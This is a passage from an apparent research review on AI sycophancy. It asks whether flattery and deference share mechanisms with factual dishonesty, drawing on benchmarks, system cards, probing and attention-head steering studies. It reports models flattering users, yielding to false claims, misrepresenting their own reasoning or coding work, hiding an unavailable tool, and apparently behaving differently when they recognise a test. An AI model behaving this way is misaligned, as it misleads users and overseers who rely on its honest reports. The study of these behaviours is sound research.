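Reliability here means how closely a test's scores would agree with those from a new set of similar questions. Suppose two traits have a true correlation of 0.8, but each test has a reliability of only 0.5. The observed correlation would be 0.4, so the traits would look much less related than they are. Repeating each test with new questions would help show whether a low correlation comes from unreliable tests or from traits that are only weakly related.

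Both readings have some support. Ye and colleagues cite work by Rehani and colleagues in which people's perceptions of sycophancy split into three factors: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People minded some of these more than others, which suggests real differences between the behaviours. But when Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, they found substantial disagreement over which behaviours count as sycophantic. The experts reliably recognised flattery and unwarranted praise as sycophantic, but not softened feedback or the avoidance of criticism. Test designers with different definitions of sycophancy will build tests that give different results.

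*Sycophantic Praise* checks its measure of excessive praise against labels from two schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, who labelled replies after reading only a definition of praise. The paper's measure had an AUROC of 0.843 against the teachers' labels, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation of the two classes. The ELEPHANT measures, which detect replies that validate users and avoid challenging them, scored 0.708. Such replies therefore tend to contain excessive praise too, but the link is too loose for either test to replace the other.

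Even a good measure may not rank similar models consistently. GPT-5.4 had a higher rate of excessive praise than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the automatic score, but a slightly lower rate in the sample the researchers labelled by hand (17.0% against 18.6%). The much higher rates for Qwen and DeepSeek are more reliable than the order of GPT-5.4 and Claude.

Comparisons between disputed facts and advice seem to count more strongly against the idea of a single trait. SycEval, which tests whether models give way to factual rebuttals, ranked Gemini as its most sycophantic model, while ELEPHANT ranked Gemini as its least. Cheng and colleagues also note that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave way on facts twice as often as a 70-billion-parameter one in earlier research, but the two had similar scores for social sycophancy. They also cite a study that found little open sycophancy in Claude 3.5 Sonnet,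 whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored high on ELEPHANT.

These are a few striking cases, though, and some compare different versions of a model. They show that we can't infer one ranking from the other, but they don't give a correlation across a common set of models. They also provide little evidence about hallucination, which neither kind of test measures.

Ben Natan and Tsur measured both bias and accuracy on plain questions. On 100 questions that invite common misconceptions, Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 87.5%, Gemini 87%, and GPT-4o and Mistral 81.5% each. All four showed sycophantic tendencies when agreeing with the user harmed no one. When the user had a bet with a friend, Claude and Mistral overcorrected and favoured the friend. Claude had the highest accuracy and Mistral tied for the lowest, so accuracy did not predict which side a model would favour.

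Two of the same models also appear in ELEPHANT, where the results better support the idea of a common trait. Claude, the more accurate of the two, was less sycophantic than GPT-4o on all 11 scores that Cheng and colleagues report. But this is only one pair of models, and their six-point difference in accuracy, measured on 100 questions, could easily be luck.

### Models steered towards truthfulness

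Cheng and colleagues also tested two Llama models that other researchers had adjusted to be more truthful. The method, inference-time intervention, shifts a model's activations in directions associated with true answers. It had already reduced open agreement with users' false claims, so Cheng and colleagues could use ELEPHANT to test whether the benefit extended to advice.

| Measure | 8B, ordinary | 8B, truthful | 70B, ordinary | 70B, truthful |
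|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates people seeking advice | 59 | 56 | 56 | 18 |
| Avoids giving them direct guidance | 73 | 75 | 73 | 55 |
| Accepts their framing | 30 | 32 | 30 | 28 |
| Validates people who behaved badly | 58 | 49 | 51 | 12 |
| Avoids giving them direct guidance | 75 | 63 | 44 | 18 |
| Accepts their framing | 35 | 43 | 40 | 26 |
| Accepts unsupported assumptions | 32 | 39 | 31 | 40 |

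(The figures are percentage points above human replies, except in the last row, where they are points above 50%. Lower is less sycophantic.)

The smaller model's advice changed little. The larger one became much less validating and gave clearer guidance, especially to people who had behaved badly. But it challenged unsupported assumptions less often than the ordinary model, and accepted the framing of people seeking advice about as often. Cheng and colleagues see some promise in the method for larger models, but conclude that it does not effectively address social sycophancy.

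Honesty about facts and honesty about a user's ideas seem to overlap partly. The larger model's validation score fell by 38 points, which should not have happened if the two traits were wholly separate. But the model did not get better at questioning doubtful premises, as it should have if they were one trait, since this is arguably the part of good advice most like correcting a fact. A less reassuring reply is of little use to the tea seller if it still assumes that each box makes money. Steering is also cruder than teaching a model when to abstain, and it may change the model's tone as a side effect.

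### Successive releases

Companies usually publish a system card with each new model, describing its safety tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had improved markedly on Sonnet 4.6 in both hallucination and sycophancy. Both improved together in this case, although Anthropic expressed a reservation about "wet blanket" replies, which err in the opposite direction from flattery.

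The results a month later were more mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model was more accurate than Opus 4.8 but also hallucinated factual claims slightly more often. Both can happen if a model abstains less, because it then gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Yet Opus 5 achieved the company's best results so far on a broad audit of behaviour, in which one model probes another in about 3,200 simulated sessions and a judge scores the transcripts on several dozen qualities. Together, these results show that factual honesty can decline while a model's general conduct improves, but they don't show that feedback to users improved, because the audit covers much more than sycophancy.

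One training example shows how a model that never flatters users could still be dishonest in this way. Given a puzzle about folding a cube, Opus 5 wrote in its private reasoning that it could not see the net clearly and would "go with B". It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent, as if it had worked through the folding.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in a test built from conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented what it had done in coding tasks four times as often as Astra, and was ten times as likely to hide that its search tool was unavailable. These tests don't measure whether the model gives its honest opinion of the user's work. Outsiders also can't easily examine the factual results. Anka Reuel and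 Mike Hardy of Stanford told Fortune (2026) that the card gave barely any detail about OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items. Google has sometimes disclosed even less. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz described its card for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro as a brief overview that mentioned many tests without giving their results.

ELEPHANT independently compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with GPT-5, which OpenAI had changed to make less sycophantic. On everyday advice, GPT-4o scored 78 points above humans for avoiding direct guidance, and GPT-5 scored 32. The score for validation fell less, from 56 to 44. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o on statements with unsupported assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". Its score for leaving the assumptions unchallenged was 45 points above chance, up from 34 for GPT-4o and the highest of any model tested.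 A developer can therefore make a model much more direct without making it more willing to question what the user takes for granted.

Even if both kinds of honesty had improved in every release, that wouldn't show that one caused the other, because developers change many other things between versions and may train against both kinds of dishonesty. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout training, from how it chose pretraining data to how it graded answers during reinforcement learning.

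The way models respond to tests may also be changing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) cites an Anthropic figure. In 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice. The figure was 43% for Mythos 5.2, a later model. Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If newer models are franker partly because they recognise a test of frankness, ordinary users may not see the same improvement.

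### Whether a model can recognise weak work

A model may praise a poor idea because it can't recognize that the idea is poor, rather than because it lacks frankness. In that case the praise is a mistake, and the remedy is to make the model more competent.

Models may overpraise some work because they misjudge its quality. Differences between subjects make this explanation plausible. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised 0.3% of chemistry answers and 1.3% of economics answers, but 41.9% of moral reasoning. GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% on moral reasoning and DeepSeek V4 Flash 67.7%. A model can often work out the right answer in chemistry or economics, but it has no such check on an essay about ethics. However, the same results would appear if the model judged the essay correctly and flattered the writer anyway because nobody could prove the praise wrong.

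The researchers sorted GPT-5.4's conversations into ten groups by how much praise the user had earned. From the lowest group to the highest, warranted praise rose about 200-fold, from 0.04 to 8.12 on their scale, while the praise GPT-5.4 gave rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. This could be because GPT-5.4 can't tell good work from bad, or because it praises users regardless of quality, and the amount of praise alone doesn't show which.

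Some of the overpraised material was easy to judge. Claude found a "poetic, contemplative quality" in the statement "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", which the researchers had included because it sounds deep and means almost nothing. A capable model would probably see this if someone asked whether the sentence made sense. The £2 loss on each box of tea is even easier to spot. Lack of competence is a much better explanation for overpraise when the user submits something that experts find hard to assess.

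Models may be poor at judging research proposals. Suppose a model agreed with experts about which of two proposals was better only 55% of the time, when a coin toss would agree 50% of the time. It would often prefer the weaker proposal even without being told who wrote either one. If it then praised a researcher's poor proposal, the praise alone would be weak evidence of sycophancy.

ELEPHANT's test of moral conflicts tries to separate siding with the user from moral judgment. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 disputes in which Reddit readers had judged the person posting not to be in the wrong, then had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's side. On average, the models told both people that they were not in the wrong in 48% of disputes. The models could be siding with whoever is asking, or they could be lenient in general. A model that cleared people at random 70% of the time would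 clear both sides in 49% of disputes (0.7 × 0.7).

A further experiment suggests that leniency, or too much trust in the story as told, explains much of the models' tendency to clear both sides. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the stories in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the dispute, and the verdicts changed little. GPT-4o cleared both sides in 35% of cases, compared with 40% before, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama did so in 68%, compared with 67%. Emotional validation depended much more on the user's involvement. GPT-4o validated both sides in 69% of disputes when the user told the story, but in only 29% when the story was about someone else.

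Better reasoning may improve the verdicts. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Alexis Wang extended the test to DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers, and found less moral sycophancy. But Cheng and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models within the Llama and Mistral families, though one might expect such an advantage if competence were the main problem.

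Attribution tests come closest to separating the two explanations. They compare the scores a model gives the same plan when it is presented as the user's and as a stranger's. If the model misjudges the tea plan, it should make the same error both times, so subtracting one score from the other removes the error and leaves only favouritism. But a model that praised everyone's plans too highly would show no favouritism, so a researcher would also need to know whether the model can tell a better plan from a weaker one. One way to find out is to show it pairs of plans without naming their owners, keep only the pairs in which it reliably picks the better one, and then present the weaker plan as the user's own. If the model now calls that plan excellent, ignorance does little to explain the praise.

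## Whether models represent falsehood and deference in the same way

Panickssery (2023), in *Reducing Sycophancy and Improving Honesty via Activation Steering*, reported that adding a direction computed from agreement with users' opinions to a model's activations lowered its scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and that subtracting the direction raised them. If deferring to a user and stating a falsehood overlap inside the model, training against one might reduce the other. Three studies from 2026 examined this more closely, and their findings appear incompatible. Two found largely separate directions for falsehood and deference, while the third found that the same few components serve both.

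### A probe for false statements misses sycophantic answers

Ying and colleagues collected true and false statements of five types: definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgments. For each type, they trained a probe on the activations of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and tested it on the other types. The probes transferred well. For example, one trained on definitions could identify false claims about fictional characters such as Frodo.

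To build examples of sycophantic lying, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and recorded its answers. They then asked again as an expert with a short biography who stated an answer. The model switched to the expert's answer in 8.5% of cases. The researchers paired each switch with a control in which the same expert proposed the answer the model had originally given.

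The model agrees with the user in both halves of a pair, so a probe can tell the halves apart only by detecting whether the model has departed from its earlier answer. This makes it a test of belief honesty. In the tea example, the model would first say that the market is worth £40 million. It would then agree with a user who says £400 million and with one who says £40 million, and the probe would have to distinguish the two cases.

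The probes for ordinary falsehood had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these pairs, barely better than chance. They did about as badly when the model played a dishonest character, for whom a true statement counted as the lie. In ordinary factual data, a true statement is usually the one the listener expects, so the probes may have learned a mixture of truth and expectation. That would help explain why they failed on sycophancy, where every answer is the one the user expects.

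But a probe trained on all the domains together worked well on all of them, including sycophantic lying. A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, so if one direction works for every kind of falsehood and another works only for facts, a probe trained on facts will probably learn a blend of the two. The part specific to facts can then make the probe perform badly on other kinds of falsehood. So a probe's failure to transfer between domains doesn't prove that they have no direction in common.

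Ying and colleagues separated the two kinds of direction by finding those that worked across all domains, removing them from the activations, and training new probes on what remained. The best general direction classified 85% to 100% of examples correctly, depending on the domain. The new probes still worked in their own domains but did little better than chance in the others.

The general directions worked well for detection but not for control. The researchers steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along each kind of direction while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured how strongly it favoured the correct answer over a wrong one. Directions specific to one domain improved the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5% on average. The general direction worsened it by about 7%, and the direction specific to sycophancy worsened it more. These effects are too small to change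 many answers, and they provide no evidence that steering a model this way to be more honest under social pressure would also make it more accurate.

### Steering towards truth and away from deference

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, came closest to testing whether pushing a model towards factual honesty also reduces deference. They worked with attention heads, components within each layer of a language model. At each point in the text, a head gathers information from earlier points and adds a vector to the model's activations. For example, a head might carry forward the name of a country when the model is about to give that country's capital.

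The researchers asked TruthfulQA questions of two small models, Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). After each answer, the user expressed doubt and asked whether the model was sure, without suggesting an alternative. The sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong. The researchers trained a probe on each attention head to tell whether a reply backed down or held firm, then steered the heads with the most accurate probes away from backing down.

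| Model | Intervention | First answer correct | Correct after pushback | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | None | 52.4 | 42.6 | 40.7 |
| | Instruction to be truthful | 62.8 | 48.1 | 40.7 |
| | Random direction in heads | 50.0 | 42.7 | 45.1 |
| | Sycophancy direction in heads | 54.8 | 53.6 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | None | 51.8 | 37.2 | 51.7 |
| | Instruction to be truthful | 58.5 | 48.2 | 37.5 |
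| | Random direction in heads | 54.2 | 39.0 | 42.7 |
| | Sycophancy direction in heads | 51.2 | 49.3 | 25.0 |

(All figures are percentages.)

Steering halved the sycophancy rate on Llama and barely changed the accuracy of its first answers. Part of the drop in sycophancy may have come from disturbing the heads, since steering in a random direction also lowered the rate by nine points. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If that was the test set, Gemma went from reversing 35 of 86 correct answers to reversing 31 of 90, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

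The researchers then compared this with steering towards truth. For that they used the directions from inference-time intervention, the method behind the truthful Llama models that Cheng and colleagues tested on advice. In Gemma, the truthful direction raised accuracy both before and after the user's challenge but did not change the sycophancy rate. The sycophancy direction lowered the sycophancy rate with little effect on accuracy.

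A model can give more correct answers after a challenge even if it abandons correct answers just as often. Suppose it answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and then abandons 40% of those answers, which leaves 30. If training or prompting it to be truthful raises the first number to 60 and it still abandons 40%, it ends with 36. Someone who counted only the final answers could mistake its better knowledge for resistance to pressure. The instruction to be truthful, which also told the models not to agree blindly with users, had this effect on Gemma: its first answers improved by ten points, but its sycophancy rate stayed at 40.7%. The same instruction improved both Llama's first answers and its sycophancy rate.

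Genadi and colleagues also measured the angle between the two directions within each head. The cosine of that angle is 1 if the directions are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Because one direction points towards truth and the other towards sycophancy, a single honesty trait would give a cosine near −1. The average was −0.22. The negative sign fits a single trait, but the size suggests only a slight connection. About ten of the 32 heads with the best truth probes were also among the 32 with the best sycophancy probes.

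The ordinary cosine can understate how much two directions have in common. A model's activations vary a great deal along some dimensions and hardly at all along others, so two probes can disagree about the quiet dimensions and still classify almost every example alike. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted each dimension by how much the activations vary:

weighted cosine = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

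Here *a* and *b* are the two directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how the activations vary. For example, if *a* = (1, 3) and *b* = (1, −3), and the variance is 9 along the first dimension and 0.01 along the second, the ordinary cosine is −0.8, which makes the directions look nearly opposite, but the weighted cosine is (9 − 0.09) / (9 + 0.09), or 0.98. In Ying and colleagues' tests, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, and the ordinary cosine explained 56%.

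The −0.22 is therefore a rough guide. The steering result is better evidence because it measures the model's behavior, but the direct comparison with truthful steering covers only one 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, disputed facts, and one kind of pushback. In Cheng and colleagues' advice tests, the 70-billion-parameter model responded much more strongly to truthful steering than the 8-billion-parameter one, so the Gemma result may not hold for larger models.

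### The same heads in twelve models

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) focuses on the components instead of the directions. Pandey gave two kinds of prompt to twelve open models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. In the sycophancy prompts, a user stated a belief about the answer to a trivia question and asked, "Am I correct?" In the factual prompts, the model had to say whether a bare statement was true or false. The two sets covered different facts.

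For each head, Pandey measured how much its output changed when the claim was wrong instead of right. The heads whose output changed most were the most important ones for that task. Pandey then compared the top of the two rankings, taking roughly the square root of the total number of heads. With this cut-off, two unrelated rankings would share about one head by chance:

expected overlap = K² / N ≈ 1

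where *K* is the number of top heads and *N* is the total. The smallest Gemma 2 model has 208 heads, and 13 of its top 15 appeared on both lists. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 57 of the top 72 did. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ran from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%.

Almost any two tasks would show some overlap, because models reuse components. Pandey tested whether this explained the overlap in the small Gemma model by replacing the true-or-false task with others. The overlap stayed at 13 of 15 with a different task that still involved judging correctness, but fell to five with one that didn't.

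Pandey then silenced the 13 shared heads by setting their output to zero while the model ran. The model's agreement with wrong claims rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on the true-or-false questions barely changed, from 69% to 70%. So in this model, the heads had been helping it resist wrong claims.

Accuracy on the true-or-false judgments stayed stable when these heads were silenced, so other components must be able to do the factual task without them. The heads take part in both tasks, but Pandey concludes that the model needs them only to resist the user, not to evaluate facts.

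The effect on deference also varies between models. Qwen3-8B agreed with every wrong claim in its test, and silencing its shared heads reduced agreement by 61 percentage points. Its true-or-false accuracy stayed at 50%, about what guessing would give. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, replacing the shared heads' output with its average had no clear effect on agreement. Pandey's explanation is that a large model has other heads that can take over. The overlap between rankings is a more general finding than the jump from 28% to 81%, which comes from one small model.

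Pandey also tested agreement on matters of taste, with claims such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza." In five models, the heads that mattered for agreement on opinions overlapped with those for false statements and sycophancy far more than expected by chance. But the opinion direction was nearly at right angles to the direction for factual correctness, with a cosine between −0.14 and 0.14. Silencing the shared heads changed agreement on opinions only slightly, increasing it in some models and decreasing it in others.

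### How one head can serve two separate directions

A head adds a vector to the activations, and that vector can carry different information in different directions. For example, a head's output might change by (3, 0) when a user's claim is false instead of true, and by (0, 3) when an isolated statement is false. Both changes have a length of 3, so by Pandey's measure the head is equally important to both tasks, even though the cosine between the changes is 0. A probe that read only the second number would detect every false isolated statement but no false user claims. Silencing the head would remove both signals, whereas steering along one direction would leave the other unchanged.

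If the change for user claims were (2, 2) instead, the cosine would be about 0.71 and the probe would partly transfer. Pandey's results for factual sycophancy are closer to this case. Among the 20 most important heads in each of six models, the average cosine between the two changes ranged from 0.43 to 0.81, although in most of the models a few heads had negative cosines. Probes trained on false user claims detected false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in the smallest.

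That is a much closer match than Ying and colleagues or Genadi and colleagues found. The difference is more likely to come from what the studies asked the models than from the type of probe, which Pandey says is partly responsible. Pandey argues that a probe trained on all the activations picks up details specific to its task, while subtracting one average from another keeps mainly what the tasks share. But the appendix that reports the 0.83 result describes a logistic-regression probe on the full activations, the same type Ying and colleagues used.

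| | Ying and colleagues | Genadi and colleagues | Pandey |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user does | States an answer as an expert | Doubts the model's answer without offering another | States an answer and asks if it is correct |
| What the researchers compare | The model's activations as it answers | Directions within heads, and their effect when steered | Heads' output just before the model answers |
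| What falsehood and deference share | A general direction, found by training on all domains | About a third of the top heads | Two-thirds of the top heads in the median model, with partly aligned directions |

Pandey's two tasks, "Am I correct?" and "true or false?", are very similar because both ask the model to judge a claim it has been given. Pandey measures the activations before the model replies, so the signal that transfers is about the user's claim. Ying and colleagues measure the activations during the model's own answer. Both results would be correct if a model represented the user's £400 million as wrong while reading it, then represented its own agreement with that figure quite differently from an ordinary false statement.

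The heads involved also depend on the kind of pushback. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that carry a user's opinion. They found mostly the same ones whether the user named an answer by its letter, described it in other words or proposed it after the model had replied. In each case, eight of the ten most important heads matched those in the original test. Only four matched when the user just expressed doubt. Several of the others carried the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. Genadi and colleagues studied this kind of doubt and Pandey studied stated answers, so they probably measured partly different mechanisms.

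In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Bajwa and Poesio compared two ways of computing a direction in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Logistic regression was better for detecting deception and a simple difference of averages was better for steering it, while the reverse was true for sycophancy. A probe's failure to transfer between behaviours therefore doesn't establish that a steering direction would also fail to transfer, or vice versa.

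### Whether the model registers the error

Pandey's title makes the strong claim that models register the user's error and agree anyway. If that is right, sycophancy about facts is a failure of frankness, and better factual training would do little to reduce it because the model already has the knowledge it needs.

The results of Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, seem to conflict with this. They measured which answer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model favoured at each of its layers. When the question came without an opinion, a preference for the correct answer emerged in the later layers. When the user stated a wrong answer first, the model never developed a strong preference for the correct one. On this evidence, the user's opinion stops the preference from forming, rather than making the model discard a right answer it has already reached.

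The two findings may be compatible because, as Chen and colleagues point out, Wang and colleagues' method detects only information that the model has already put into the form of an answer. A head could carry the information that the user's claim is wrong without it ever becoming a preference for the right answer.

To look for earlier signals, Chen and colleagues used questions that a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly once the user had stated an opinion. They copied activations one layer at a time from the run without an opinion into the run with one, and checked whether this restored the correct answer. In the same Llama model, which has 32 layers, the user's opinion began to influence the result at around layer 12. The model retrieved an answer only after layer 16, so the opinion biases the retrieval.

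Most of the opinion's effect passed through a small number of attention heads. When the researchers replaced the output of the four most influential heads with their output from the run without an opinion, the model gave the user's wrong answer on 13.5% of these questions instead of all of them. Disabling a single head raised accuracy by as much as 44 percentage points on questions with a wrong opinion, and lowered it by at most six points on questions without one. In the other two models, the effect was spread across more heads.

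Silencing these opinion heads makes a model less deferential, but silencing Pandey's heads made the small Gemma model more deferential. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how Pandey found the heads, which was by contrasting right opinions with wrong ones. Because the user states an opinion in both cases, this contrast picks out heads that respond to truth, not to the opinion itself. When a user makes a wrong claim, one set of heads may therefore represent what the user believes and another whether it is correct, with the model's answer depending on both.

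This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that a model changes its answer when the user's influence exceeds the margin by which the model had favored that answer. Factual training could increase that margin by strengthening the signal that a claim is wrong. It would not necessarily weaken the heads that carry the user's opinion, because a plain question contains no user opinion.

In Ying and colleagues' experiment, too, the model may not always have known better. The user had a doctorate and stated a considered view, and the model switched less often when it had been confident in its first answer, so in some cases the expert may have persuaded it. There would then be no falsehood for a probe to find, because the model's belief would have changed along with its answer. The successful joint probe shows that the activations distinguish switched answers from unswitched ones, but not that the model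 still represents its first answer as true.

### What changes after pretraining

How similarly a model represents falsehood and deference can change with post-training. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their pretrained versions. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes for ordinary falsehood detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 before post-training and 0.62 after. (These probes used slightly different settings from the ones that scored 0.55.) In the 8-billion-parameter chat model, the probes scored 0.59. Two Qwen models showed the same pattern, but only when the researchers constrained the probes more tightly, so the size of the effect depends partly on the method.

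Post-training therefore seems to separate the two. This may be why Panickssery's direction affected both behaviours, since that experiment used a pretrained Llama 2 model. The separation is also discouraging for anyone who hopes factual honesty will carry over to users' own ideas, because developers mostly train against hallucination after pretraining. But post-training involves many changes at once, so the comparison can't show which of them caused the separation.

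Chen and colleagues found a related change in attention heads when they compared the pretrained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with its chat version, using the same questions and wording. The heads that retrieve answers had almost identical effects in both models, but the ten strongest opinion heads in the chat model had more than twice the effect of the same heads in the pretrained one. Post-training amplified the user's influence and barely changed the retrieval of facts, which is hard to reconcile with a single honesty trait that rises or falls as a whole.

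Later training can also reduce deference without removing the overlap that Pandey found. Meta built Llama 3.3 from the same pretrained 70-billion-parameter model as Llama 3.1, with updated post-training. Agreement with wrong claims fell from 39% in Llama 3.1 to 3.5% in Llama 3.3, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. When Pandey erased the sycophancy direction from each model's activations, agreement rose by 10.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 and by 27 points in Llama 3.3, so the newer model's resistance depended more on that direction.

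Meta may have changed many things between the two releases, so Pandey ran a controlled version on two smaller models. Each was trained on 1,000 pairs of replies to users who stated an answer to a trivia question. The preferred reply corrected the half of users who were wrong and agreed with the half who were right, so that the model could not succeed by always disagreeing. A placebo version used the same prompts with the preferences shuffled.

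| | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong claims, before training | 28% | 52% |
| Agreement with wrong claims, after training | 2% | 28% |
| Probe transfer (AUROC), before training | 0.844 | 0.674 |
| Probe transfer (AUROC), after training | 0.836 | 0.648 |
| Probe transfer (AUROC), after placebo training | 0.843 | 0.676 |

Probe transfer here means how well a probe trained on false user claims detected false statements. The shared representation hardly changed, although behaviour changed a great deal. Pandey also found the reverse change in behaviour between a Mistral model and Zephyr, a chat model that other developers had made from it. Zephyr was 3.6 times as sycophantic, yet the rankings of its heads for the two tasks matched each other about as closely as they did in Mistral. A model can become more or less deferential while the same components still serve both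 tasks, so a developer who finds shared heads can infer little about how the model will treat its users.

### What shared heads and separate directions imply for transfer

It is tempting to conclude that if two behaviours run through the same heads, then training one must change the other. The approximation that Bottman and Oblomkov use for spillover shows why it need not. The spillover from item *i* to item *j* depends on the inner product ⟨∇xᵢ, ∇xⱼ⟩. Consider the weights *W* that turn a head's internal signal *v* into its output *Wv*, and let *g* be the direction in that output to which the final verdict is sensitive. The inner product for these weights is then

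⟨∇xᵢ, ∇xⱼ⟩ = (gᵢ · gⱼ) × (vᵢ · vⱼ)

Both factors have to be large for training to carry over. If the two tasks feed similar signals into the head but the model reads the results along perpendicular directions, the first factor is zero and so is the spillover, even though both tasks use the same weights. If the cosine were 0.2 for the first factor and 0.5 for the second, with vectors of equal length, the spillover through these weights would be a tenth of the direct effect. These numbers are only an illustration, because none of the three studies measured these quantities during factual training.

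Shared heads make transfer possible, and partly aligned directions make some transfer likely. For disputed facts, Pandey's alignment of 0.43 to 0.81 suggests that training a model to recognise false statements could also help it recognise a user's false claim. But Genadi and colleagues' steering result suggests that the model may still back down when the user merely expresses doubt.

*H-Neurons* (2025) is more encouraging because it starts from hallucination itself instead of from true and false statements. The researchers identified individual neurons associated with hallucination, and amplifying them made models more sycophantic and more willing to accept false premises and follow harmful instructions. They interpret these neurons as reflecting a general tendency to comply at the expense of accuracy. Training against hallucination might weaken that tendency and so reduce deference. However,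 following harmful instructions more readily is not the same as being less honest, so the common factor may be compliance rather than honesty.

None of the three main studies tested requests for feedback. Pandey's opinion prompts are the closest, since they have no factual answer, and on those prompts the directions were almost unrelated. But agreeing that pineapple belongs on pizza is still very different from judging a business plan, where some judgments are better supported than others.

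Flattering feedback can also be harder to detect than agreement with a false claim. When a model agrees that the tea market is worth £400 million, it makes a false statement, which a probe for falsehood could detect. But a flattering review that leaves out the £2 loss may contain no false statements, so a probe could correctly classify every sentence as true and still miss the flattery. Detecting it would require a comparison closer to Ying and colleagues' pairs. Researchers would ask the model for its neutral assessment of the plan, then look for a signal that separates reviews that match that assessment from reviews that leave out its main criticism.

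## Whether agreement, praise and opinion-following are one behaviour

Suppose a developer stops a model from agreeing with a user's false claim that the tea market is worth £400 million. If agreement, praise and opinion-following all come from one habit of pleasing the user, the model should also stop calling the user's tea plan brilliant. If they come from separate habits, it may keep praising the plan. Several groups have tested this by changing one behaviour inside a model and checking whether the others change too.

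### Steering agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared three behaviours. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim, and in genuine agreement it repeats a true one. They define sycophantic praise as an exaggerated compliment to the user, whether or not the user is right. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, the reply "You are brilliant. I think 18-12 = 5" counts as both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

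The researchers built one dataset of arithmetic problems and eight of simple statements, such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. They varied the truth of the claim independently of the presence of praise. To rule out ignorance, they kept a question only if the model, when asked neutrally, was right in at least 80% of 50 attempts and gave the correct answer about 2.7 times the probability of the next best. They also added phrases that fall just short of praise, such as "perfectly adequate", so that a direction for praise could not simply track flattering-sounding words.

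Each direction was computed from the activations at the end of the reply. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical (cosine 0.99), but by layer 25 they were nearly unrelated (0.07). The praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both at every depth (cosine below 0.2). Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

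Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered three of the models along each direction and measured all three behaviours.

| Model | Direction steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another | Layers with a selective effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
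| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

(Changes are in percentage points, averaged over all layers. An effect is selective if it is at least three points and at least three times the side effect.)

The largest side effect was in Llama, and it was a fifth the size of the effect on praise. Erasing the praise directions from the activations also left the two kinds of agreement as easy to detect as before.

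The behaviours could still be steered separately on harder questions, but the effects were much smaller. Qwen3-30B agreed with users' misconceptions in 49.8% of replies on a version of TruthfulQA. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered that only to 45.3%, while genuine agreement changed by 0.2 points. Steering along the praise direction had almost no effect on either.

Other researchers had already steered "sycophancy" with a single direction, but that could work even if sycophancy were several behaviours. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with every behaviour in the mixture. For example, a direction halfway between two perpendicular ones has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so steering along it changes both.

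### Compliments compared with judgments of work

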